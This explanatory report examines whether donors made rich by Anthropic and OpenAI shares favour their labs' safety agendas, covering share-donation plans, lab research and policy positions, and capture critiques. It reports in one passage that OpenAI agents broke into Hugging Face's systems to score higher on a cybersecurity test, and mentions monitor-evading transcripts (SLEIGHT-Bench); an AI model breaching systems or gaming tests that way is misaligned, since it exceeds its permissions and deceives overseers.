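# Do donors made rich by frontier-lab shares favour their own companies' approach to AI safety?

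## Who the donors are and how company shares become gifts

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. The two whose shares have made the most donors rich are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. OpenAI valued itself at $852 billion in March 2026, and Anthropic announced a valuation of $965 billion two months later, according to NPR (Ruwitch, 2026). Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Founders and early staff own a good deal of this stock, and many have promised to give much of it away. Some of the money will probably go to AI safety, the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. The labs do safety research themselves and take positions on safety law, so people in the field have begun to ask whether donors who owe their wealth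 to a lab will favour that lab's approach.

Most of the promised money has not yet reached a charity. Who will direct it, and when they can, depends on the details of share plans and stock-market rules.

### The donors

Anthropic's seven co-founders, who include the siblings Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president, hold the largest personal stakes among its donors. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they could do without losing control of the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before listing in the United States, describes a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the general stockholder vote and no economic rights. A company that the founders own together holds that share, so they would keep its votes after giving away the equity they pledged. A separate trust elects most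 of the board. Each founder would also keep a fifth of their stake, worth about $4 billion on average at the listing price.

Anthropic employs about 5,300 people (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Associated Press). About half of them take part in the company's equity donation programme, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), which draws on the plan documents filed with the S-1.

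Former employees are harder to count, because they usually keep their vested shares (those already earned through length of service) and Anthropic's disclosures group them with current staff. Many donors described publicly as former employees also still work at the lab. The distinction matters because a gift from a current employee is quite different evidence about how owning shares affects a donor's judgement than a gift from someone who left over a disagreement.

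A few departing employees have been willing to lose their shares. OpenAI staff who left used to risk losing their vested equity unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign, although he estimated that his equity made up about 85% of his family's wealth. The terms became public that May, and OpenAI then said it would not take back anyone's vested shares, so Kokotajlo did not have to give up the money.

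Outside investors are a useful comparison because they bought shares without working at the lab. The best known are Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who invested early in Anthropic, and his wife Cari Tuna. They fund Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that has directed more than $8 billion since 2014. Pollard reports that, according to a spokesperson, the couple moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally.

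Many people in all these groups have some link to effective altruism, a movement that asks people to give where evidence and reasoning suggest a donation does the most good. Its followers have focused mostly on global health, animal welfare and risks from AI. Thousands have signed the Giving What We Can pledge, a public promise to donate at least 10% of their income. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* names Dario Amodei, his co-founder Jack Clark and their colleague Amanda Askell among the signatories, though it adds that the Amodeis have distanced themselves from the movement. (Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.) Sam Bankman-Fried, an earlier large backer of the movement, went to prison for fraud at his cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and charities that had counted on grants from his foundation suffered.

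### From a share to a grant

At Anthropic, gifts of shares have usually started when an employee joins. New staff could pledge part of their equity grant, the shares or options that come with the job, and Anthropic promised to add shares of its own. By most accounts, people who joined from 2021 to 2024 could pledge up to half of their grant, and Anthropic would add three shares for each one pledged. From 2025, it reportedly offered one share for each one pledged, on up to a quarter of the grant.

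An employee with a grant of 100,000 shares who pledges the maximum gives charity four times as many shares under the early terms as under the later ones. Under the early terms, the employee pledges 50,000 shares and the company adds 150,000, so charity receives 200,000, twice the original grant. Under the later terms, the employee pledges 25,000 and the company adds 25,000, so charity receives 50,000. At the listing price of $83, those gifts are worth $16.6 million and $4.15 million. Anyone who meant to give eventually had a strong reason to commit early, often years before knowing what the shares would be worth.

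The autumn 2026 filing confirms the two ratios. Canelakes reports a match of 3-for-1 for longer-serving employees and 1-for-1 for newer ones. Outsiders had wondered whether the cut applied to people who had already enrolled. It evidently did not apply to all of them, since longer-serving staff still get 3-for-1. The evidence is weaker for the caps of a half and a quarter and for the exact year of the change. A 2022 job listing advertised the early ratio and the cap of a half, but the rest comes from informal accounts by people who follow the programme.

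Anthropic pays the match in Class N stock, which has the same economic rights as ordinary Class A stock but no voting rights. Class N shares generally convert to Class A when a charity sells them to an unrelated buyer, so the lack of voting rights should not reduce what the charity receives. The company's other shareholders bear the cost because each new share dilutes their stakes. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that Anthropic showed prospective investors a non-cash expense for the future gifts.

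The shares then typically go into a donor-advised fund, an account at a sponsoring charity. The donor gives up the assets permanently, takes any tax deduction at that point, and recommends grants later. The law sets no minimum annual payout for these accounts. Sponsors publish the grants they make but generally do not say which donor recommended each one, so an outsider may see a large gift to a safety organisation but be unable to trace it to a lab employee. Anthropic works with several providers, including Daffy, whose chief executive Adam Nash told Pollard that people in AI "are giving now". His claim should be treated with some caution because he sells these accounts, and they appeal to donors partly because they have no deadline for giving.

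Donors become more firmly committed as their shares move from pledge to completed gift. Canelakes quotes the S-1's description of the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with timing, amounts and recipients all undecided. Giving What We Can's 10% pledge is not legally binding either. Donors cannot take back shares already in a donor-advised fund, even if they change their minds. It is unclear whether Anthropic could enforce pledges by staff who have not yet transferred their shares.

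Most of the shares also cannot move yet. While Anthropic was private, its staff could sell only when the company arranged it. In February 2026 it opened a tender offer, an organised sale to approved buyers, in which current and former employees could sell up to $6 billion of stock. The November listing replaced that arrangement with a lock-up, a period during which existing holders agree not to sell. The lock-up loosens in steps:

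- On the first day of trading, non-founder directors and officers, current and former employees and consultants could together sell up to 315 million shares, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). A cap of 10% of that group's locked-up securities applied, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) explains.
- Batches of 303 to 353 million shares follow on 15 December 2026, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February 2027, and about 1.7 billion more after the company reports its results for 2026.
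- For most holders the last restrictions end by mid-May 2027, 180 days after the prospectus, or sooner if the results for the first quarter come out earlier.
- The founders may have to wait until November 2027, although part of their holding comes free around the 180-day mark.

Pollard reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

Someone still has to choose who receives the money. Kumar Garg, who runs the philanthropic adviser Renaissance Philanthropy, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". Staff with demanding jobs may well leave the choice to advisers. Coefficient Giving now runs pooled funds for individual causes and solicits donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year. Longview Philanthropy and the Astralis Foundation offer similar help with AI safety grants. Donors who use these services decide little beyond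 the cause, so if their grants favoured a particular approach to AI safety, that would partly reflect the adviser's preferences.

### OpenAI's donors

Much less is public about OpenAI. It had not filed for a listing by June 2026, so it had published no prospectus describing its share plan or any lock-up. Its staff have sold shares in company-run sales, including one in October 2025 in which current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of stock at a company valuation of $500 billion. Donating shares in a private company normally requires the company's consent, and OpenAI seems to have given it only in occasional windows, including one in late 2025. It has no known equivalent to Anthropic's match.

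There is also no known counterpart to the joint 80% pledge. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a co-founder, signed the Giving Pledge in 2024, a public moral commitment by very rich people to give away most of their wealth, which is not legally binding. He told a US Senate hearing in 2023 that he held no equity in OpenAI, and his fortune came largely from other investments. If so, his giving would not count as lab-equity giving, though his position would give him other reasons to care how OpenAI fares. Conclusions about lab-equity donors therefore rely heavily on Anthropic, which has an unusual staff and an unusually generous donation match, and may not apply to other labs.

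### Funds tied to the companies

Each company also has a large pool of shares that is meant for public purposes and that no individual donor controls. These pools are poor evidence of how founders or staff choose to give, though headline writers often count them together with personal pledges.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced its Public Benefit Fund, a limited liability company that it wholly owns. The fund received 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the company on a fully diluted basis, which counts shares that options and similar rights could still create. The board may add another 2% for each 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. Canelakes cites a report that the baseline is the listing price of $83, which would make the first addition possible at about $124.50 a share.

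Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company made the fund a subsidiary rather than a 501(c)(3), the standard American tax-exempt charity, so that it could switch between kinds of giving. It mentions large donations to established nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people as possibilities. It also rules out using the fund's Anthropic shares for lobbying or political giving. A subsidiary offers less assurance that the money will serve charitable purposes, because it answers to its owner, while a 501(c)(3) is bound to those purposes by law. Anthropic has yet to publish the fund's governance rules or a timetable for payouts. Safety research may not be a priority for the fund, since Anthropic says it does that work inside the company, where it also has commercial value.

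Anthropic also makes gifts and grants outside the fund. Canelakes lists a $50 million pledge for charities around San Francisco and $200 million for work on how AI affects jobs. A local community foundation will hold the $50 million in a donor-advised fund.

The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns part of OpenAI and appoints the company's board. AI Coachella Valley (2026), a regional news brief, put the stake at about 26%, or roughly $220 billion. That dollar figure matches 26% of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation in its March 2026 funding round, but it would be too high if the new shares issued in that round diluted the foundation's percentage. The foundation has its own charitable duties, which give it more formal independence than a subsidiary has, but it still depends on the company's success for nearly all of its wealth.

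### How large the sums are

Two estimates of the value of the founders' pledge differ widely. Transformer calculated the first from Anthropic's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion. Forbes had estimated that each founder held about 1.8% of the company, which makes each 80% pledge worth roughly $5.4 billion, and the seven together $37.8 billion. The Associated Press put the same pledge at $112 billion at the November listing price. The company's value had roughly quadrupled in the meantime, but the pledge's value had only tripled. Either new share issues had reduced the founders' combined stake from about 12.6% of the company to a little over 9%, or the Forbes estimate was too high.

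The usual figure for everyone and everything else at Anthropic is $156 billion, an estimate by the technology news site TechCrunch that Canelakes examines in detail. The estimate excludes the founders and assumes a share price of $95, where the stock traded early on its first day.

| What the sum counts | Amount | Price or valuation | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' 80% pledge | $37.8 billion | $380 billion company, February 2026 | Revocable promise |
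| The same pledge, revalued | $112 billion | $83 a share, November 2026 | Revocable promise |
| Shares pledged by staff | about $23 billion | $95 a share | Estimate; irrevocable once in a donor-advised fund |
| Company match on those shares | about $53 billion | $95 a share | Estimate of what the plan would add |
| Public Benefit Fund | about $80 billion | $95 a share | Held by a company subsidiary |
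| Staff pledges, match and fund together | about $156 billion | $95 a share | Sum of the three rows above |

The two founder figures are for the same promise at different dates, so adding them would double-count it. The $112 billion and the $156 billion do not overlap, but they use different share prices. At $83 a share, the $156 billion falls to about $136 billion, making the combined total about $248 billion. About $132 billion of that would come from founders and staff, and the other $116 billion from the company's own stock. All these values change with the share price. By 23 November, three trading days into the listing, a fall in the price to $87.64 had already cut TechCrunch's estimate by $12 billion.

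TechCrunch reports staff pledges of $23 billion and an Anthropic match of $53 billion, or about 2.3 company shares for each pledged share. If Anthropic matches every pledge at either three to one or one to one, roughly two-thirds of the pledged stock belongs to people on the early three-to-one terms. So staff giving so far has come mostly from people who joined when Anthropic was small.

Staff have not pledged most of their wealth. If the 315 million shares released on the first day were a full 10% of that group's locked-up holdings, the group held about 3.15 billion shares, worth about $260 billion at the listing price. Staff pledges at the same price come to about $20 billion, well under a tenth of that. The comparison is crude, because the $260 billion figure includes options and former staff's holdings, and may exclude pledged shares already in donor-advised funds. Still, it suggests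 that later, voluntary decisions about giving could matter more than existing pledges.

Forecasts of yearly giving have become outdated. When Anthropic was reportedly raising money at a valuation of about $60 billion, one rough estimate put donations by its founders and staff at $90 million a year before any match. It assumed that they owned 30% of the company, that half of this had vested, and that a fifth of them would donate a fifth of their equity over four years. The company's value has since grown about 25-fold, and about half of the staff take part in the donation programme. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated that the valuations of the leading American AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy. This is a forecast of annual giving across several companies, and is separate from the $37.8 billion figure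 for the founders' February pledge.

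## What would count as favouring an employer's safety agenda

A donor with Anthropic shares who pays for research into the inner workings of language models is funding work that Anthropic also does, but a safety donor with no shares might fund the same team for the same reasons. Judging whether lab-equity donors (people whose giving comes from shares in a frontier lab) favour their employer's safety agenda therefore requires knowing what each lab researches and lobbies for, and how other safety donors spend their money.

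### What the labs research

Anthropic does most of its safety research by experimenting on current models. Its Fellows programme pays outside engineers and researchers to work with Anthropic mentors on some of the company's highest-priority questions, so the programme's subjects are a fair guide to the agenda. In 2026 Anthropic listed these:

- Scalable oversight looks for ways to keep models helpful and honest once they surpass people in some fields.
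- Adversarial robustness and AI control aim to keep a system safe when someone attacks it, or when the system itself may be working against its overseers.
- Model organisms are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave, so that they can study how the failure arises.
- Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what a model is computing internally.
- AI security and model welfare (whether models have interests that matter morally) complete the list.

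Recent papers on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* show the usual method. SLEIGHT-Bench, from May 2026, is a set of transcripts that exploit blind spots in AI systems that monitor other AIs. A July paper reports a test of a way to confine dangerous knowledge to separate modules of a model, which an operator can switch off.

Anthropic also tells outsiders what it would like them to study. Its *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) lists open problems that members of its Alignment Science team thought important. The team was asking what research people could do today that "AI developers will find useful" for making future systems safe. It did not present the list as complete, and the question leaves out work that could matter a great deal for safety without being useful to a developer in this sense, such as an argument that nobody should train a certain kind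 of system.

Anthropic's Fellows programme spreads the same priorities to the researchers who take part. Mentors pitch projects, and fellows spend four months on what Anthropic calls "empirical research questions aligned with Anthropic's overall research priorities". More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. Over 65% have published work from their fellowship, and over 40% of an early cohort went on to join the company. A donor who funds a former fellow's project may therefore be funding Anthropic's agenda without consulting Anthropic.

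OpenAI's safety work looks similar from outside. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a catalogue of the field, lists OpenAI's updated Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company tests for and guards against dangerous capabilities. It also lists a study of whether more computing time to answer makes models harder to trick, and a pilot exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Google DeepMind's safety teams also work on oversight, interpretability, control and risk assessment. Because the labs' work overlaps so much, research grants can show a preference for lab-style research (experimental work on current models, like the labs' own) but can hardly show loyalty to one lab over another.

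Other kinds of safety work are quite different. Researchers in mathematical and conceptual alignment theory study what would make any highly capable agent safe, and rely on proofs and arguments more than on tests of today's models. Others study how a halt to AI development could work, including how one country could check that another wasn't secretly training a banned model. Campaigners try to win public support for such a halt. In March 2026 Transformer wrote that it was reasonable to suspect that little Anthropic money would reach PauseAI, Evitable or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which are all sharply critical of the race to build more powerful AI. It expected the money to go to evaluators, alignment researchers and "pragmatic" governance groups. It also doubted that groups pushing for less regulation, such as the Abundance Institute, would benefit. So observers expect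 donors to lean towards the middle of the debate, and support for deregulation would be a poor sign of that lean.

Real grants are hard to sort into these categories, especially grants for evaluations, the tests that measure what a model can do and how it behaves. A grant for better tests could help a lab clear a model for release, but the same tests could also be used to trigger a pause across several developers, as *Coordinated Pausing*, an early policy paper, proposed. The paper cited a survey of 51 experts in which 98% agreed that labs should test for dangerous capabilities and 93% agreed that labs should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous ones.

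### Transparency, testing and state laws

The labs differ more on policy. In June 2025 Dario Amodei argued in the *New York Times* for federal transparency rules and against a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI regulation, as CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reported. Anthropic then backed SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Amodei later said the company had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

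In June 2026 Anthropic said that transparency was no longer enough. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for a law requiring developers to test their most powerful models and submit the results to an independent evaluator. The government could block or deter dangerous deployments, with fines tied to a company's global revenue. The rules would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of total computation, by developers that earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. The company opposed federal override of state laws, known as preemption, unless Congress passed a law at least as strong as the one Anthropic proposed.

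Anthropic's position amounts to support for legal limits that could delay or stop a lab's release of a model. A donor who funds work on mandatory testing may therefore be backing that position, even though the rules could cost Anthropic money.

OpenAI had published its own federal proposal eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI gave far more detail on preemption than on the measurement methods, risk thresholds or assessors the system would need. This is one outside group's reading, but it suggests OpenAI wanted relief from state laws more urgently than Anthropic did.

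Support for some preemption is a weak sign of loyalty to a lab, though. The Great American AI Act, a federal draft of June 2026, would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but judged it harmful on balance because of its preemption clause and wanted Congress to fix the bill. A donor with no lab shares could easily agree with him.

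### Karnofsky's case for safety that does not slow companies down

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first adopted in 2023, set out the safeguards required at each level of AI capability, and many readers took it as a promise to pause if those safeguards were not ready. Version 3, released on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's main justification was that if it slowed down alone, it would fall behind and less responsible developers might take the lead.

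Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a fuller defence. He co-founded Coefficient Giving and is married to Daniela Amodei, so his household has a founder's stake in the company. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) said that safety policies should aim for the most risk reduction per unit of "business pain", though he did not claim that profits matter in themselves. He worried that burdensome rules with small benefits would divert a company's most safety-minded staff, encourage people to meet the letter of a rule and ignore its purpose, and provoke a backlash against safety work in general.

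Karnofsky applied this to the old policy's requirements for more capable models. Anthropic thought it might well reach those capabilities within two years. It would then have to protect its models against theft by state-backed attackers. Karnofsky thought this impossible in that time without a pause, or something close to one, perhaps lasting years. If Anthropic paused alone, he expected some rivals to see an opportunity and keep going.

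Karnofsky also did not expect a pause by one company to persuade governments, because a company can lose confidence that its models are safe long before it can prove that they are dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protections because it could no longer make a good case that a certain risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky also said that the threat of a compulsory pause put enormous pressure on staff to conclude that models had not reached the threshold for one, though he did not think their judgements had been unreasonable.

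His argument about regulation bears most directly on donors. He had observed that policymakers care a great deal about whether companies can adopt a safety practice without holding the industry back. If companies adopt "more and more risk-reducing things that don't slow them down", he wrote, the law can gradually make those things compulsory. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* provides some evidence for this. It found that US states had passed modest laws that mirrored industry practice, while the most demanding proposals had failed. But we would see the same pattern if companies had blocked the laws that would cost them most.

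Karnofsky agreed that society cannot leave safety to the companies, and thought a unilateral pause might someday be the best way to raise the alarm. In the LessWrong comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic replied that the labs partly determine how much political will there is, and that Anthropic should tell the public that a pause is possible and desirable. Karnofsky told other critics that he had seen almost no political appetite for slowing AI immediately, but by the autumn his own chief executive was calling for a slowdown.

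A donor who finds Karnofsky's case convincing will probably fund evaluations, better safeguards and modest legislation, and so will a donor who mainly wants to protect the value of Anthropic shares. Their grants could look identical, so a pattern of giving cannot establish a motive on its own.

### The calls for a slowdown

In June 2026 OpenAI called for an international organisation whose powers would include slowing frontier development when needed. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* noted that Anthropic had made a similar statement the week before. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They did not call for an immediate slowdown.

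That summer OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described Sam Altman as a leading proponent of acceleration, but reported that after the breach he said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Gibson's *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (2026) reported that Altman told staff the company was considering slowing down.

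Amodei made the most detailed proposal. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI was now speeding up its own development and that companies had to slow the growth in capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He set out three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access to its work. Anthropic committed to this step alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
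3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, including ways to check compliance.

Amodei said that pacing does not mean halting training. He also wrote that pausing in 2023 would have "made little sense", because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He expected coordination to let companies do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A leading company has much less to lose from a slowdown that binds every company than from one it undertakes alone.

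### Anthropic's leaked draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to make its case to a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

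Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, identified several weaknesses. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Commerce could never set standards for them. The court would not have to defer to Commerce or the evaluators. It would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, users and the public, but would not have to weigh the harm of allowing it. The draft would also override several state AI laws and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risks. Hashim found some provisions better than FRONTIER's, including those on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

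Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says that an Anthropic spokesperson described the draft as one that "represents the proposals" in the company's June framework. The draft matched the framework only in part, because in June Anthropic had asked governments and industry to set standards for evaluators, and the draft gave Commerce no power to do so. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs called the preemption wording "not precise enough" and promised a revision. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that Amodei said in December that some congressional offices had asked for the text, that he had not read it and that staff had gone beyond their task. The June framework is therefore the better guide to Anthropic's stated position, while the draft is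 better evidence of what its policy staff were willing to put before Congress.

Amodei defended Anthropic's wider record in a reply to Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had criticised the draft. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarises Amodei's list of costly choices, including strict filters against biological misuse, a delayed model, a refusal to sell to Chinese companies and support for export controls. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI had stopped supporting export controls. Several of Anthropic's positions have evidently cost it revenue, so a policy can be lab-friendly without being profitable.

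"Lab-friendly" here means that the donor's own lab has endorsed a policy or could follow it without slowing down. Those two conditions used to coincide more often than they do now. Since September, Anthropic has endorsed a coordinated slowdown that would slow Anthropic too. Each grant therefore has to be judged against the position of the donor's lab on the date of the grant:

| Purpose and date of a grant | Donor with Anthropic shares | Donor with OpenAI shares |
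|---|---|---|
| Defend state AI laws against a weak federal override, June 2026 | Agrees with the lab | Probably disagrees |
| Campaign for an immediate halt to training, 2025 | Disagrees | Disagrees |
| Promote an international body able to slow frontier AI, autumn 2026 | Agrees | Agrees |
| Maintain export controls, October 2026 | Agrees | No longer agrees |
| Seek stronger federal blocking powers than Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Disagrees with the draft | Unclear |

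Cases where the labs disagree are the most informative. If Anthropic's donors supported export controls and OpenAI's donors did not, general enthusiasm for AI safety could not explain the difference. Either loyalty to an employer or a tendency for people to join the lab whose views they already share could explain it.

### Comparing lab-equity donors with others

If lab-equity donors gave 70% of their AI safety money to lab-style research, they might simply be doing what the whole field does. One participant in the LessWrong discussion of Karnofsky's post guessed that about 60% of the field's talent and funding outside the labs had moved into evaluations and the safety commitments that depend on them, though another thought this was an overstatement. The guess shows why a baseline is needed, but it cannot serve as one because it covers only part of lab-style research and counts people as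 well as money.

The baseline has to come from a comparison group, meaning similar donors without lab shares. The lean is then a subtraction:

lean = lab-style share among lab-equity donors − lab-style share among comparison donors

In an invented example, if lab-equity donors give 70% to lab-style research and other safety donors give 60%, the lean is 10 percentage points. If the other donors give 75%, the lean is minus 5 points, meaning lab-equity donors favour lab-style work less than their peers do. The same subtraction works for policy grants and for political donations by staff.

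Donors made rich by lab shares should be compared with donors who care about AI safety, give similar sums in the same years, and have comparable links to effective altruism. Outside investors such as Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna help to separate the effect of working at a lab from the effect of owning part of one, but because they own stakes themselves, they are a poor baseline for donors with no stake. Shared advisers can also hide a lean. If both groups give through the same pooled fund, their grants will be identical and the measured lean will be zero, even if the fund's managers strongly favour lab-style work.

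The result can also depend on whether evaluations count as lab-style research. Suppose, again with invented figures, that evaluations make up 20 of the lab-equity donors' 70 percentage points and 5 of the other donors' 60. Excluding evaluations would leave 50% and 55%, so the lab-equity donors' lean towards lab-style research would change from plus 10 points to minus 5. Researchers should fix their categories before looking at the grants and ideally report the result both ways.

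### What secrecy does to the test

All this assumes that outsiders can see who made each grant, but donor-advised funds will conceal the donors behind many of them. Suppose lab-equity donors disclose 30% of their safety giving, and 80% of the disclosed money goes to lab-style research (both figures are invented). Disclosed lab-style grants then make up 24% of their total safety giving (0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24). The true share could be anywhere from 24%, if none of the hidden 70% goes to lab-style research, to 94%, if all of it does.

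If the comparison group gives 60% of its money to lab-style research, the lab-equity donors' lean could be anywhere from minus 36 to plus 34 percentage points. The lean is plus 20 points if only disclosed grants are counted. Lab-equity donors would match the comparison group exactly if about 51% of their hidden money went to lab-style research, and the disclosed grants don't rule that out.

More disclosure narrows the range of possible shares, because the gap between the lowest and highest equals the portion of giving that is hidden. If 80% of the disclosed money kept going to lab-style research, donors would have to disclose more than 75% of their giving before the lowest possible share rose above 60% and proved that they favoured it. Even that assumes full information about the comparison donors, who also use donor-advised funds.

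Researchers could narrow the range sooner by assuming that hidden grants resemble disclosed ones, but there is good reason to doubt that they do. An employee may willingly publicise a gift to an interpretability group but prefer not to disclose one to a campaign against their employer. Disclosed grants would then exaggerate how much donors favour their employers' approach.

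## The view that a financial stake pulls giving toward the employer

Many critics expect donors with lab equity to favour their employer even if all of them mean well. The critics argue that thousands of people who own the same shares, see the same colleagues every day and consult the same few advisers will mostly fund the same groups. Groups that want to restrain the lab would then receive less money without anyone intending it.

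### How separate choices could add up

The fullest version of this argument is a March 2026 essay on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. The essayist first described where the money came from. Effective altruists decided that AI safety was one of the most important causes, and some joined AI companies to work on it. Those companies became enormously valuable, and their employees' wealth is now starting to flow back, through charities and advisers that the movement built, to the organisations that evaluate and criticise the companies.

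The rest of the argument is about how donors choose. Employees hear about safety mainly from colleagues, and over time they are likely to absorb the company's idea of useful safety work. They feel they are learning, but an outsider may think their views are narrowing, and it is hard to tell which is true. Many of their friends also work at labs, and they all own shares that could lose value if a regulator stopped their company from releasing a model. Donors who are short of time also rely on a small pool of experts. Julian Hazell of Coefficient Giving has estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide seriously evaluate AI safety grants.

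The essayist expected much the same winners and losers as Transformer did, with little money going to groups that want to restrain Anthropic. "Nobody needs to make a phone call," the essayist wrote. Donors would have to agree enough to shape the field, but not unanimously.

The essayist called the result capture, meaning that funding weakens an organisation's ability to produce findings that threaten the funder. A drug company that pays the institute evaluating its drugs creates this problem even if the drugs work and the researchers are honest. The essayist therefore argued that donors' sincerity doesn't protect against capture, but admitted that the weakest step in the argument was from many individual preferences to capture, because a community may simply be funding what it believes in.

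A shared mistake could also last a long time. People who fund malaria nets can count nets and deaths, so they will eventually find out if their theory is wrong. The catastrophes that AI safety donors most want to prevent have not happened, so donors rely on expert opinion, and many of the experts work at the labs or at organisations close to the labs.

Other critics on the forum worried more about the theory of safety that the money would spread. One commenter thought that Anthropic's approach rests on three assumptions: that people can make superintelligent AI act as they intend, that building more advanced systems helps them do so, and that technical research reduces the risk of extinction more than activism or strict regulation does. For someone who rejects these assumptions, a large increase in research grants could do harm by reassuring legislators and the public. This objection would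 apply even if the donors owned no shares; a financial stake would only help explain why they were slow to reconsider.

Transformer quotes Anthropic's Karnofsky as saying that the company's employees "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might review its safety claims. Anthropic's scaling policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company, but a reviewer could meet that rule and still depend on gifts from people who own Anthropic stock.

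### Holly Elmore's accusation

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, goes further and accuses the funder Open Philanthropy of serving Anthropic. She was an effective altruist for a decade, organising at Harvard and working at the research group Rethink Priorities, before she left to campaign for a halt to AI development. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she says Open Philanthropy gave her "nonsensical reasons" in 2023 for not exploring a pause, and did so "because they serve Anthropic's interests".

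Elmore believes that status and friendship matter as well as money. In her farewell post to the forum, *Influence from within on AI doesn't work, so bye bye*, she described the people she had been trying to persuade as being on the AI industry's "money and glory payroll". If status and friendship matter as much as she believes, they would also affect donors who own no lab shares.

Her best-known target was Joe Carlsmith, who moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic in late 2025. *The moral critic of the AI industry*, an interview with Elmore for the website Foom, reports that she summed up his decision in one word: "Sellout." Carlsmith had raised the financial problem himself in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, where he promised to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave the company or see its shares fall, but recognised "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives".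 A commenter asked why he would accept any equity in a job that could involve judging whether Claude was safe to train further or deploy.

Elmore's evidence about Open Philanthropy's motives is thin. The organisation did have ties to Anthropic, through Moskovitz's early investment and Karnofsky's marriage. But as one reader pointed out to her, a funder may turn down a group because it opposes the group or because the group fell just short of its standard. The law also bars Good Ventures, the private foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, from paying for political campaigns and allows it to do very little to support lobbying.

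PauseAI US has also found money elsewhere, and Elmore names the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its funders. The fund's main backer is Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. So at least one person with a stake in Anthropic has helped to pay for a campaign to halt its work, though he never worked there and leaves the fund's grant decisions to others because of his conflict of interest.

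The evidence supports her charge against effective altruists in general even less. A reply to her farewell post cited a survey of EA Forum users in which 13% opposed ever building artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people), 26% wanted a pause now, and only 5% wanted to speed up. Another reader had given PauseAI $30,000. Her defenders answered that she was mainly criticising people who believe the labs are endangering everyone but stay on friendly terms with them.

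### What a costly law would do to a donor's budget

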